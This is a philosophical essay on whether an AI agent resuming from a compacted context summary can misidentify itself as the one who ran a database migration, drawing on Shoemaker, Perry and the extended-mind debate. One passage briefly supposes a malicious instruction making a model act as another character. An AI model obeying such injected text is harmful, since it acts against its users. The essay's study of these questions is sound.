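If the operator tells the agent, "That summary came from a different run," the agent should give up the claim "I ran the migration". But the summary is still a first-person report of a migration, so the agent has good reason to think that whoever wrote it ran one.

Morgan rejected a similar argument about memory because the challenger supplies part of the evidence for the fallback claim. The operator's remark adds no such evidence, because the agent could already see that the line was a report and that something had written it. The agent's fallback claim therefore meets the original-grounds requirement, and the agent's judgment is open to misidentification.

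The result is less clear if the operator says only, "You didn't run the migration." Perhaps another run did, or perhaps nobody did and the summary records a command that never finished. The failing tests don't help much, since tests can also fail because nobody has run the migration. Still, a report that a job is done is normally evidence that somebody did it, so "Something else ran it" is a reasonable guess, unlike the shot in the dark that Evans described. Similarly, a clerk may have put someone on the passenger list who missed the boat, but the list is still evidence that someone sailed.

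The agent's grounds also divide into parts. The words support the claim that whoever wrote them ran the migration, and their place in the context supports the claim that the writer was this agent. So the judgment is open to wh-misidentification even if that requires separate grounds for "someone did it" and "it was me", as with the empty dish of oranges and the peel in Mary's hand. Set out in Wright's way, the reasoning would be:

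1. The writer of this line ran the migration.
2. I am the writer of this line.
3. So I ran the migration.

The agent still needs the middle line even though the summary contains the word "I", because in a stranger's letter "I" refers to the stranger. Šekrst makes a related point with John Perry's example of a shopper who may know that the shopper with the torn sack of sugar is making a mess without yet being able to think "I am making a mess". To think that, he has to identify himself as that shopper. Likewise, the agent could know a good deal about the writer of its summary without knowing that it ran the migration itself. If the summary's line read only "Ran the database migration", the agent would need a slightly different identification, "this is a record of my work".

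The test for grounds supports the same conclusion, though less firmly, because a model's answer is weak evidence of what it relied on. Lindsey found that models can make up reasons afterward. If asked how it knows that it ran the migration, the agent might answer, "It's in my summary." A summary can describe anyone's work, so the identification depends on the word "my", even though the answer sounds like the woman's answer that she remembers being on a ship.

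### Otto's notebook

The case for immunity starts from the likelihood that the agent reads the line in the summary and gets on with the tests without considering who wrote it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers describe a man, Otto, who uses a notebook in this way. He has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes down what he learns and carries the notebook everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They hold that something is a belief because of the role it plays, and that the notebook plays that role for Otto.

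One could instead explain Otto's walk by his belief that the museum is at the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many", because Otto relies on the notebook so constantly that mentioning it adds nothing to the explanation. A defender of immunity can extend this point to the agent. Its belief that it ran the migration seems enough to explain why it works on the failing tests and doesn't run the migration again, with no need for a further belief about who wrote the line.

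Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one, and a self-written summary has at least the first three:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant. The summary is in the agent's context at every step.
- He can get at the information without difficulty. So can the agent.
- He automatically endorses what he reads. Agents often do the same, sometimes with entries that nothing in their history supports.
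- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason. The same model wrote the agent's summary from its own history, though the word "consciously" may not apply.

Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the fourth feature is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. If it is necessary, a line from another run isn't part of the agent's memory, and a defender can say that mistakes caused by such lines don't count against that memory. But the agent has the same text to go on whether the line came from its own run or another, and excluding these mistakes makes memory immune by definition, which was James's complaint about Fernández. If the feature isn't necessary, a line inserted from another run can become part of the agent's memory, and the agent can "remember" doing what another agent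 did. So comparing the summary to Otto's notebook doesn't establish logical immunity on either view.

The example also makes the notebook look safer than it is, because the museum's address isn't about Otto, so it hardly matters who wrote it down. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler gives Otto a twin, Ingo, who has the same disease and shares the notebook. Neither can tell who wrote a given entry, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. This works well for addresses. But suppose an entry reads "I paid the plumber". Otto may know from the entry that one of them paid, and be wrong only in thinking it was him.

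### What a notebook can teach its owner about himself

Gertler asks how Otto knows what he believes. She imagines that someone secretly replaces his notebook for about an hour with a copy that puts the museum on 51st Street. An hour is too short for the copy's contents to count as Otto's beliefs. If he consults it to find out what he believes about the museum, he will get the wrong answer, because he assumes that this notebook plays the usual role in his life. Ingo would have to make the same assumption to find out what Otto believes. Gertler concludes that Otto has no special access to beliefs in the notebook, though he may have special access to his current thoughts.

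Otto's assumption is a background presupposition, which by Morgan's standard isn't enough to show that he could misidentify himself. The entry about the plumber is better evidence, because it leaves Otto with another claim he can make if he has to give up his first one.

In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) accepts that Otto's notes play much the same role as information stored in a brain, but concludes that neither belongs to the mind, which she takes to consist only of current attitudes and experiences. This view doesn't settle whether memory judgments are immune, because immunity belongs to a judgment that someone makes now and depends on the grounds for that judgment, wherever the information was stored. For the same reason, showing whether the summary is part of the agent's mind wouldn't settle whether judgments based on it are immune.

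Carter and Pritchard (2018), in *Extended Self-Knowledge*, discuss a version of Otto who uses his notebook to record his own beliefs, feelings and desires. He seems to learn about these only indirectly, from a page that anyone could read. Carter and Pritchard reply that if he uses the notebook as automatically and uncritically as other people use their memories, his knowledge of himself is as direct and authoritative as theirs. They also deny that introspection must be private. But their reply depends on stipulating that the notebook and a memory work alike, and automatic use doesn't determine what he could still reasonably believe if someone corrected him. He might read "I am angry with the doctor", accept it automatically, and then learn that his brother wrote it. He would still have reason to think that somebody had been angry with the doctor.

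In *Extending Introspection*, Schwengerer proposes a more secure form of self-knowledge, in which Otto follows the rule "If your notebook says that p, believe that you believe that p." If Otto automatically endorses what he reads, this rule can't mislead him, because by the time he concludes that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, he does believe it. He doesn't need to know who wrote the entry, which helps with typed notes on a phone, where there is no handwriting to recognize. But Schwengerer grants that Otto has to recognize the notebook as his.

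For the agent, this rule protects the judgment "I believe that I ran the migration". Once the agent accepts the line, it has that belief, in whatever sense a model has beliefs, no matter who wrote the line. But accepting the line doesn't make it true that the agent ran the migration. A similar rule for actions would be "If your summary reports that you did something, believe that you did it", and that rule is only as reliable as the summary. So Schwengerer's defense works for present beliefs, but the dispute about memory also covers past actions.

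### What a careful harness can guarantee

An engineer could design the harness so that an agent receives summaries only from its own run. This would resemble Shoemaker's picture of the actual world, in which a person's memories all come from their own past. The design still wouldn't provide logical immunity, because a bug or an attacker could put another run's summary in the same place, and the agent would read it the same way.

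A self-written summary might not even provide de facto immunity. Suppose a subagent ran the migration and reported back, and the main agent then wrote "I ran the database migration" in its summary. After compaction, "I am the writer of this line" is true, but "the writer of this line ran the migration" is false. The agent can still conclude that something ran it. To prevent this mistake, the harness would also have to make sure that each summary credits the main agent only with its own actions, perhaps by compiling summaries from a log of commands. Human memory doesn't need two separate safeguards, because people don't normally remember from the inside what an assistant did for them.

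With both safeguards, the agent's judgment would have only de facto immunity. A passenger list would offer the same protection in a town where no two people shared a name and the clerk never made a mistake. The judgment "I was on that ship" would still rest on an identification, which would always happen to be true. Memory seems to offer more, because someone who learns that a remembered voyage wasn't hers usually has no remaining reason to believe that anyone made it.

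Recanati's view that a state's function settles whom it concerns could support the claim that a summary is more like memory. A defender could say that summaries in a certain place in the context have the function of informing a run about its own past. If another run's summary appeared there, the agent would then have an illusion about its own past, and its mistake would be an error of predication. The proposal has some plausibility, since harnesses do use summaries so that a run can continue its work. But when Recanati's woman with the rewired nerves learns that a feeling doesn't come from her own legs, the feeling alone gives her no reason to believe anything about anybody else's legs. The line about the migration is different because it is an ordinary English sentence, and wherever it appears, it reports that its writer ran a migration.

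That leaves the absence of conscious inference. The agent may well have made no such inference, but Recanati's example of the cat on the mat shows that this isn't enough for immunity. He asks whether the person is disposed to retreat to a weaker claim. With an agent, we should ask whether the retreat would be reasonable, because a model that never considered that something else might have run the migration could just be reasoning badly.

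### The agent's history before compaction

Before compaction, the agent's context contained the command that ran the migration and its output verbatim. By Shoemaker's rule, a judgment from memory keeps whatever immunity the original judgment had. So even if the summary preserved the agent's grounds perfectly, the immunity of "I ran the migration" would depend on whether that judgment was immune when the agent first made it.

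The original command appears in an assistant message, so some models will give it the internal mark, or self-index, that Li and colleagues found. In Qwen3.8-27B, this mark is as strong near the end of a message as near the beginning, whereas the difference between user and system messages shrinks by half. A model with this mark may not need to think about who wrote its verbatim history, which would make that history more like memory than a summary is.

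However, a model that loses the mark can still read the message. The models that Li and colleagues edited correctly reported the last number in a message at least 93 percent of the time under every edit. So these models can keep what a message contains while losing the information that it is theirs. If the same is true of commands, an agent could tell from its verbatim history that something had run the migration and be wrong about whether it had done so itself. This is still a conjecture, because the messages in the experiment were neutral descriptions of other things. Li and colleagues suggest studying agents' records of their own actions next.

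Unlike a summary, a verbatim history also lets a model rebuild its earlier internal states. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that the results a model stores as it processes text can include something like a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line, and its stored results carried this forward to the end of the line. If a conversation moves to another server, that server usually recomputes the results from the transcript, and the same model gets nearly the same ones.

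### Learned memory that nobody can read

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REMORY*, describe a system from October 2026 that preserves more of the history than a summary does:

1. The agent's model writes an ordinary summary.
2. A separate "memory network" processes the history and the summary and produces up to 4,096 *soft tokens*. These are lists of numbers that go into the model where words would normally go but don't correspond to any words.
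3. The harness puts the soft tokens after the summary, and the agent continues from both.

At the next compaction, the memory network processes the old soft tokens along with everything that has happened since, so information can survive several compactions.

Xia and colleagues trained the memory network in two stages, without changing the agent's own model. They first taught the network to produce soft tokens from which the agent's model could repeat a passage. Then they gave the model a summary with soft tokens and trained the network to reduce the divergence *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) at each token of the response, where *q* is the model's predictions from the compacted context and *p* is its predictions from the full history. The divergence measures how far *q* departs from *p*.

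The soft tokens carried information that extra text did not. On 92 questions about long collections of documents, adding the tokens raised Qwen3.8-27B's score for citing the right sources from 57.0 to 61.0, whereas adding text of about the same length left it at 56.9. On a test of business tasks, the same model's score rose from 35.5 to 45.3 with the tokens. The sources in the citation test were documents, so the improvement there does not show that the tokens help an agent remember who did what.

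In some respects, soft tokens resemble the tissue that surgeons grafted onto Larry's brain more than a summary does. They come from a particular history, nobody can read them, and they are meant to make the agent carry on as if it still had that history. Suppose a harness gave one agent the soft tokens from a run in which another agent had carried out a migration. If the tokens worked as intended, the first agent might carry on as if it had carried out the migration itself. Evans would say that it had an illusion about its own past, as long as the tokens gave it no reason to believe that something else had carried out the migration.

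The tokens might well give the agent such a reason. The network first learns to preserve passages that the model can repeat, so the agent might be able to recover the command and its output from the tokens. It would then be in much the same position as an agent reading a transcript. In REMORY the agent still has the written summary too, with its line about the migration. To find out what the tokens alone support, researchers would have to give an agent another run's tokens without the summary and ask it what happened and who did it. Xia and colleagues instead measured how well agents did their tasks and how good their next actions were.

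### What an agent's "I" may refer to

So far, "I" has referred to the run, including everything it did before compaction. The question *mine or yours* may be less simple if "I" refers to something else. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several other candidates without assuming that a language model is conscious. "I" might refer to the underlying model, to the process running it for one user or for many, or to the model together with the stored state of a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin add personas, stable characters with recognizable traits and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be.

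A model's descriptions of itself may not answer the question. Hao and Ho found that training could change what a model identified with. Šekrst points out that unstable self-descriptions don't by themselves show that "I" fails to refer, because it could refer to the deployed system regardless of what that system writes.

The choice affects whether the agent's judgment is true. Suppose the agent has never performed a migration, but the harness mistakenly gives it a summary from another run of the same model, and that run performed one for a different shop. Both runs are playing the helpful assistant.

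| What "I" refers to | "I ran the migration", from the run's own summary | The same judgment, from the other run's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | True | False |
| The run since its last compaction | False | False |
| The model | True | True |
| The assistant character in this run | True | False |
| The assistant character in every run | True | True |

Beckmann and Butlin's argument gives some support to the second row, though the row may look perverse. They hold that when a different model takes over a conversation, a new mind probably replaces the old one, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results. Compaction also discards most of the stored results, so by the same reasoning the agent that reads the summary might be a successor to the one that ran the migration. It would then misidentify itself even if the summary were accurate. Beckmann and Butlin could resist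 this, since they count a model's participation in a single conversation as one individual, and a compacted conversation is arguably still the same conversation. David Chalmers's view, which they reject, avoids the problem more directly by counting whatever takes over a conversation's context as part of the same individual.

If "I" refers to the model, mixing up two of its runs can't make the judgment false. The judgment still isn't immune, because the agent would be wrong if the summary came from another company's model. The judgment also becomes true too easily, since a popular model handles a huge number of conversations and "I ran the migration" would be true if any run had carried out the migration in question. An agent that then concluded that *this* shop's database was ready would make a mistake like Larry's when he combines "I was in the Sagrada Familia" with "I am in bed seven".

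A further problem is that the model's character can change within a single run. Suppose a malicious instruction made the model behave as a different character while it ran the migration, and the helpful assistant returned after compaction. If "I" refers to the assistant character in this run, then "I ran the migration" is false, even though the same model wrote and read the summary in the same run. A harness that checked only which run a summary came from would miss this error.

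## What changes when another model writes the summary

When an agent reads "I ran the migration" in a summary it wrote, its judgment that it ran the migration already relies on the belief that it wrote the line, so that judgment is open to misidentification. If another model wrote the summary, whether the agent is right about who acted still depends more on whose history the summary reports than on who wrote it.

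### The writer and the history

The agent's own model or another model may have written the summary, and the summary may describe the agent's own run or a different one. The table uses the example of the agent updating an online shop's software.

| Who wrote the summary | Whose history it reports | Example | Can the agent be wrong about who acted? | Can it be wrong about what was done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
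| The agent's own model | The agent's own run | Just before compaction, the agent writes "I ran the migration" | Yes, if a subagent ran it | Yes, if the migration never finished |
| Another model | The agent's own run | A smaller model writes "The assistant ran the migration" | Yes, if a subagent ran it, or if the agent doesn't realize that it is "the assistant" | Yes, if the smaller model misread the history |
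| The agent's own model | Another run | The harness gives this agent a summary from a run that updated a different shop | Yes, even if the summary is accurate | Yes, if the summary is also inaccurate |
| Another model | Another run | The agent receives a smaller model's notes on the other shop | Yes, if it takes the notes to be about itself | Yes, if the notes are also inaccurate |

The agent can make both mistakes in every row, but an accurate summary protects it only in the first two rows. If the summary describes the agent's own run and correctly records who did what, an agent that assumes the summary is about itself will be right. If it describes another run, an agent that makes the same assumption will be wrong about who acted, even if the summary is accurate.

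Only the first row describes a self-written summary, and the second and fourth describe externally written ones. The third fits neither term because the same model wrote the summary, but from a history that isn't the reader's.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes unfinished commands that led to errors about what was done. For the second row, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Context Compaction Under GPT-5.5*, advises Codex users to compact with a model known to work reliably with OpenAI's compaction service. Vaughan also suggests rules for the summarizer's prompt, which cover the reasons for decisions, the state of the files, running processes and next steps, but not which agent did what.

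*Cross-Session Summary Contamination in Claude Code*, a bug report by phpmypython, describes a case similar to the third row. When a user started a new session, Claude Code looked for earlier conversations in the same folder that had no summary. It summarized them but saved the summaries in the new session's file. The report describes the contents of these files, so it doesn't show that an agent ever acted on a misplaced summary.

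Agents also receive text from other runs by design. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announces a feature that lets Claude Code sessions send each other messages.

### Memory and testimony

Someone might argue that the writer matters most, because an agent whose own model writes the summary is in effect reminding itself of what it did, while an agent reading another model's summary relies on testimony. Judgments based on testimony aren't immune to error through misidentification. For example, a mother may tell her grown daughter, "You were on that ship as a baby." If the mother has mixed up her children, the daughter may know that one of them was on the ship and be wrong only in thinking it was her.

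The argument is right about testimony, but it wrongly implies that the agent loses its immunity because another model wrote the summary. Judgments based on a summary the agent wrote itself aren't immune either. If the agent's verbatim history gave it any immunity, the agent lost that immunity when the harness replaced the history with a description, regardless of who wrote it.

Who wrote the summary is also a poor guide to whether the agent will be right about who acted. If a different model faithfully summarizes the agent's run, the agent will be right. A summary from another run of the agent's own model will mislead it, even though the style may be exactly what the agent would have used. A simple program that copied commands from a log might do better than any model.

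This shows that an agent may be safer from misidentification when another model writes its summary than when it writes its own. Its judgments from a faithful outside summary still aren't immune to that error, just as judgments from a passenger list aren't immune even when the list is right about every name.

An agent reading a summary it wrote relies on the identification "I am the writer of this line". If another model wrote the summary, the agent relies instead on "I am the agent this line is about", and it could know exactly which model wrote the line without knowing that the line is about itself.

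### Lingens and his biography

In *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), Perry describes a reader who lacks this identification. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Perry says that no matter how much Lingens learns, he won't know who he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens".

The biography may be complete and accurate, and Lingens may believe all of it. Suppose he reads in it that Lingens once crossed the Atlantic. If a librarian tells him who he is, he can conclude "I once crossed the Atlantic", and he can do the same with every other sentence about Lingens. All these judgments rest on one identification, that he is Lingens. If the librarian has confused him with another reader, these judgments may all be false, but he will still know that Lingens crossed the Atlantic. An agent that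 reads "The assistant ran the migration" is in much the same position, except that the harness usually puts the text where the agent will take it to be about itself.

Lingens would be no closer to knowing who he is even if the book were an autobiography he had written before losing his memory. The library is full of books in the first person, so he couldn't tell from reading "I once crossed the Atlantic" that the "I" refers to him.

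Lingens can still know other things about himself. Perry (2023) gives the example of Elwood, a war hero with amnesia, who says "I am hungry". Elwood doesn't know who he is, but he knows whose mouth to put the food in. Similarly, an agent that has just resumed needs a summary only to know what it did before compaction, not to know which command it is issuing now.

### "I", "you" and "the assistant"

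The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains why speakers can't communicate beliefs about themselves by passing the same beliefs to their listeners, like packages. When Muhammad Ali said "I am the greatest", he wanted his listeners to believe that Ali was the greatest, not that they themselves were, so they had to form a different belief from his. Philosophers call this adjustment recentering.

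Package delivery works in the unusual case of a self-written summary. The reader should take on the writer's belief "I ran the migration" unchanged, because the reader and writer are the same agent. But if the harness gives the summary to a different agent, that agent will also accept "I ran the migration", and its belief will be false. Perry makes a similar point with a madman called Heimson, who believes he is David Hume. Hume and Heimson can both think "I am the author of the *Treatise*", but only Hume is right.

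A model that summarizes another agent's work has to choose among several wordings:

- "I ran the migration." Taken literally, this is about the summarizer, which ran nothing. The agent has to read it like a ghostwritten autobiography, in which "I" stands for the subject of the book.
- "You ran the migration." The agent doesn't need to know any name or description of itself, but it does need to be the one the summarizer was addressing. A librarian who says "You are Rudolf Lingens" to the wrong man misleads him in the same way.
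- "The assistant ran the migration." This stays true wherever the summary ends up, as long as it's clear which assistant it means. The agent still has to work out that it is that assistant, and in a run with several subagents it may get this wrong.
- "Ran the migration." The agent can only judge who did this from where the text appears and how the harness introduces it.

The third wording seems the safest, but it can leave out that the summary is about the agent reading it, which the agent needs to know in order to act. In another of Perry's examples, he and a companion both believe that a bear is about to attack Perry. Perry rolls up in a ball and the companion runs for help. They behave differently because only Perry thinks "*I* am about to be attacked". If a summary records that the assistant promised not to touch the payments table, an agent that believes this but doesn't realize that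 it is that assistant may see no reason to leave the table alone.

### Whose judgment it is

Salje argued that Larry's judgment about the Sagrada Familia is immune to misidentification whichever thinker his "I" refers to. When another model writes the summary, three parties contribute to the judgment "I ran the migration": the run that did the work, the model that described it and the agent that reads the description. So Salje's argument might seem to protect the agent as well.

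The agent that reads the summary is the entertainer, if a language model can be one, since the judgment occurs in its processing. It is also the closest thing to the neural thinker, because its model produces the judgment. The author is harder to identify. By the standard that makes Earl the author of Larry's judgment, both the run that carried out the migration and the summarizer have a claim to be the author. If the summarizer had written "A subagent ran the migration", the reader would not have judged "I ran it".

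Neither reading of "I" gives a believable result. If "I" refers to the summarizer, the agent's judgment is false even when the summary accurately describes the agent's own run. If "I" refers to the run that did the work, the judgment is true even when the summary has gone to the wrong agent.

It's more plausible that the reader has all three roles. Larry's graft gave him an impression that already seemed to be of his own past, whereas a summary gives the agent a sentence, and the agent has to judge for itself whom the sentence is about. Salje contrasts remembering with spotting one's name in a newspaper story and only then realizing that the story is about oneself. Reading an outside summary is more like reading the newspaper. If so, the agent's "I" refers to the agent, and Salje's argument adds no protection beyond Evans's reply. Evans's reply doesn't help either, because the summary gives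 the agent reason to believe that something ran the migration.

### Summaries of work the agent never did

In October and November 2025, users of Cursor, a coding tool, reported that their agents seemed to have received the wrong summaries. *Data contamination in Cursor conversations*, a thread on the company's forum, begins with a user whose project was a JavaScript website but whose agent received a summary about writing instructions for a small Python program. Other users found that after compaction their agents tried to build web applications with Flask, a Python framework, though nobody had asked for one. One of these agents noticed that the folder contained files for an unrelated task, concluded that it was in the wrong folder, and planned to create the Flask files anyway.

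If such a summary came from another user's session, an agent that judged "I was asked to build a Flask application" would be misidentifying itself, because a different agent was asked. Cursor's staff gave another explanation for later cases. In *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, a thread from 2026, an agent had said that its user asked for a function on Amazon's cloud service. An employee replied that Cursor had released a fix and that models sometimes made up content while summarizing. If the model made up this request, nobody had asked for the function, and the agent's mistake was an error of predication. The 2025 thread closed without an explanation, but several users there had seen much the same Flask request, so a shared source is possible.

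Readers may not be able to tell from a summary's text which of these errors it has caused. In *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, a user thought that some unfamiliar content was too specific to be random, but admitted that this wasn't proof. Cursor's staff answered that models can invent very specific names, file locations and projects. In *Chat includes info from an unknown repo*, an employee looked into another user's complaint by checking the company's logs, found only one account and a single session, and concluded that the model had made the content up. The logs are much better evidence than how realistic the content seemed.

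A more likely case of misidentification comes from OpenClaw, a program for running agents, though the evidence is one user's own diagnosis. HoffDesk's *Bug Report* (2026) describes three agents in the same group chat. When OpenClaw compacted the conversation, it merged all three agents' messages into each agent's session as assistant messages. *Compaction Ghost Bug Analysis* (2026), from the same website, adds that agents then thought they had already replied when they had not. Suppose the agent called Socrates saw a reply by the agent called Daedalus in an assistant message and judged "I have already replied". Socrates would be wrong only about which agent had replied. It could make this mistake even if OpenClaw had copied every message word for word.

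### Disowning one's own work

A wrong label can also cause the opposite mistake. Codex has labeled summaries as the work of "another language model" even when the same model wrote them. An agent that believed the label might report "I didn't run the migration; another model did" when it had run the migration itself.

Like R.B.'s failure to own his memories, this is not a counterexample to immunity. But the agent may mistake another model, such as one the operator uses for smaller jobs, for the one that ran the migration. It then knows that something ran the migration but is wrong about which model did.

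The label may do little harm while the agent is working. The Codex introduction, as badlogic reproduces it, also includes an instruction to build on the existing work and avoid duplicating it, which is good advice whoever did the work. The mistake matters more when someone asks the agent to report what it did. An agent that thought it hadn't done the migration might omit it from a list of its changes to the database.

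If the user changes models mid-task, "another language model" may be accurate. Suppose one model runs the migration and writes the summary, and another resumes from it. For the new model, "I ran the migration" is true if "I" refers to the whole run and false if it refers to the new model itself. The model may have changed even if the session is the same. Anthropic says that a reopened Claude Code session continues on the model it was using, with exceptions that depend on the user's settings.

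A summary can avoid the problem by identifying the run and the model separately, as in "This run carried out the migration while model A was doing the work." That sentence is true whatever "I" refers to, as long as the reader belongs to that run, and it's enough to keep the new model from running the migration again.

### What a summary leaves open

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a formula for what an agent can learn from a summary. Let *m* be the summary, *h* a possible history, and *s* a claim the agent is interested in. Assume that *m* depends only on *h*, so that anyone who knew the full history would learn nothing more about *s* from the summary. Then:

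> P(*s* | *m*) = Σ P(*s* | *h*) × P(*h* | *m*), summed over all histories *h*

The probability of *s* given the summary is an average of its probability given each history that could have produced that summary, with more weight on the likelier histories. If *s* is true in some of these histories and false in others, the agent should be uncertain about it. The summary can't contain more information about *s* than the history did.

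Liu and colleagues apply the formula to the state of a task. They train a model to write summaries that reduce its uncertainty when it answers a question about how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing. The question doesn't cover who made the progress, so a summary could score very well on this measure without making clear whether the agent or a subagent ran the migration.

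If *s* is "I ran the migration", then each *h* must specify which run is reading the summary and which run the summary came from, as well as what every run did. In an example from David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, two agents could have complete logs of both their runs and not know which log was their own.

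By Bayes' rule, the probability of a history *h* given a summary *m*, P(*h* | *m*), is proportional to P(*m* | *h*) × P(*h*). The first factor depends on the writer, because it is the probability that the writer would produce this summary from that history. If a summarizer often writes "I" for a subagent's work, histories in which a subagent ran the migration get more weight. The second factor depends partly on the harness, because it includes the probability that the harness has delivered a summary from another run.

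### An invented case of misdelivered summaries

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 100,000 agents resume work, each with a summary that contains the line "I ran the database migration". One summary in 1,000 comes from another run, and no agent that receives such a summary has run a migration itself. In 2 percent of the summaries, whichever run they come from, the line is false because the migration never finished.

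A *provenance record* is information about where a summary came from. Here it is the number of the run the summary came from, which the harness checks against the number of the run about to read it. Suppose this check stops 99 of the 100 misdelivered summaries and none of the correctly delivered ones.

| | No misdelivered summaries | 1 in 1,000 misdelivered | 1 in 1,000 misdelivered, with a check |
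|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that judge "I ran the migration" | 100,000 | 100,000 | 99,901 |
| Right | 98,000 | 97,902 | 97,902 |
| Wrong only about who ran it | 0 | 98 | 1 |
| Wrong because the migration never finished | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,998 |

De facto immunity amounts to the zero in the first column. An agent reads the same line in all three columns, so nothing in the summaries accounts for that zero. If a bug made the harness misdeliver 30 percent of the summaries, 29,400 agents would be wrong about who ran the migration, though they would read the same line.

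In the formula, the record replaces P(*h* | *m*) with P(*h* | *m*, *r*), where *r* is the result of the check. A matching run number leaves almost no probability on histories in which the summary came from another run. But the probability that "I ran the migration" is true rises only from 97.9 to 98.0 percent, because most of the errors in this example are about what happened. The record helps the other 99 agents more. If the harness shows them the summary and labels it as coming from another run, they can conclude that some other run carried out the migration, and about 97 of them will be right.

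Checking the run number also can't detect work by a subagent, because that work belongs to the same run. Suppose a subagent ran the migration in 5 percent of the cases that the third column counts as right. The check would then miss another 4,895 agents that are wrong about who ran it. To prevent these errors, the record would have to show which agent ran each command.

The harness could compare the run numbers without telling the agent. The agent would then have the same grounds as before but would be wrong less often. Or the harness could show the agent the record: "This summary comes from run 17, and you are run 17." The agent would have better evidence that the summary was its own, but it would also be relying openly on an identification. The woman with the passenger list would be in the same position if the list gave a passport number and she checked it against her own.
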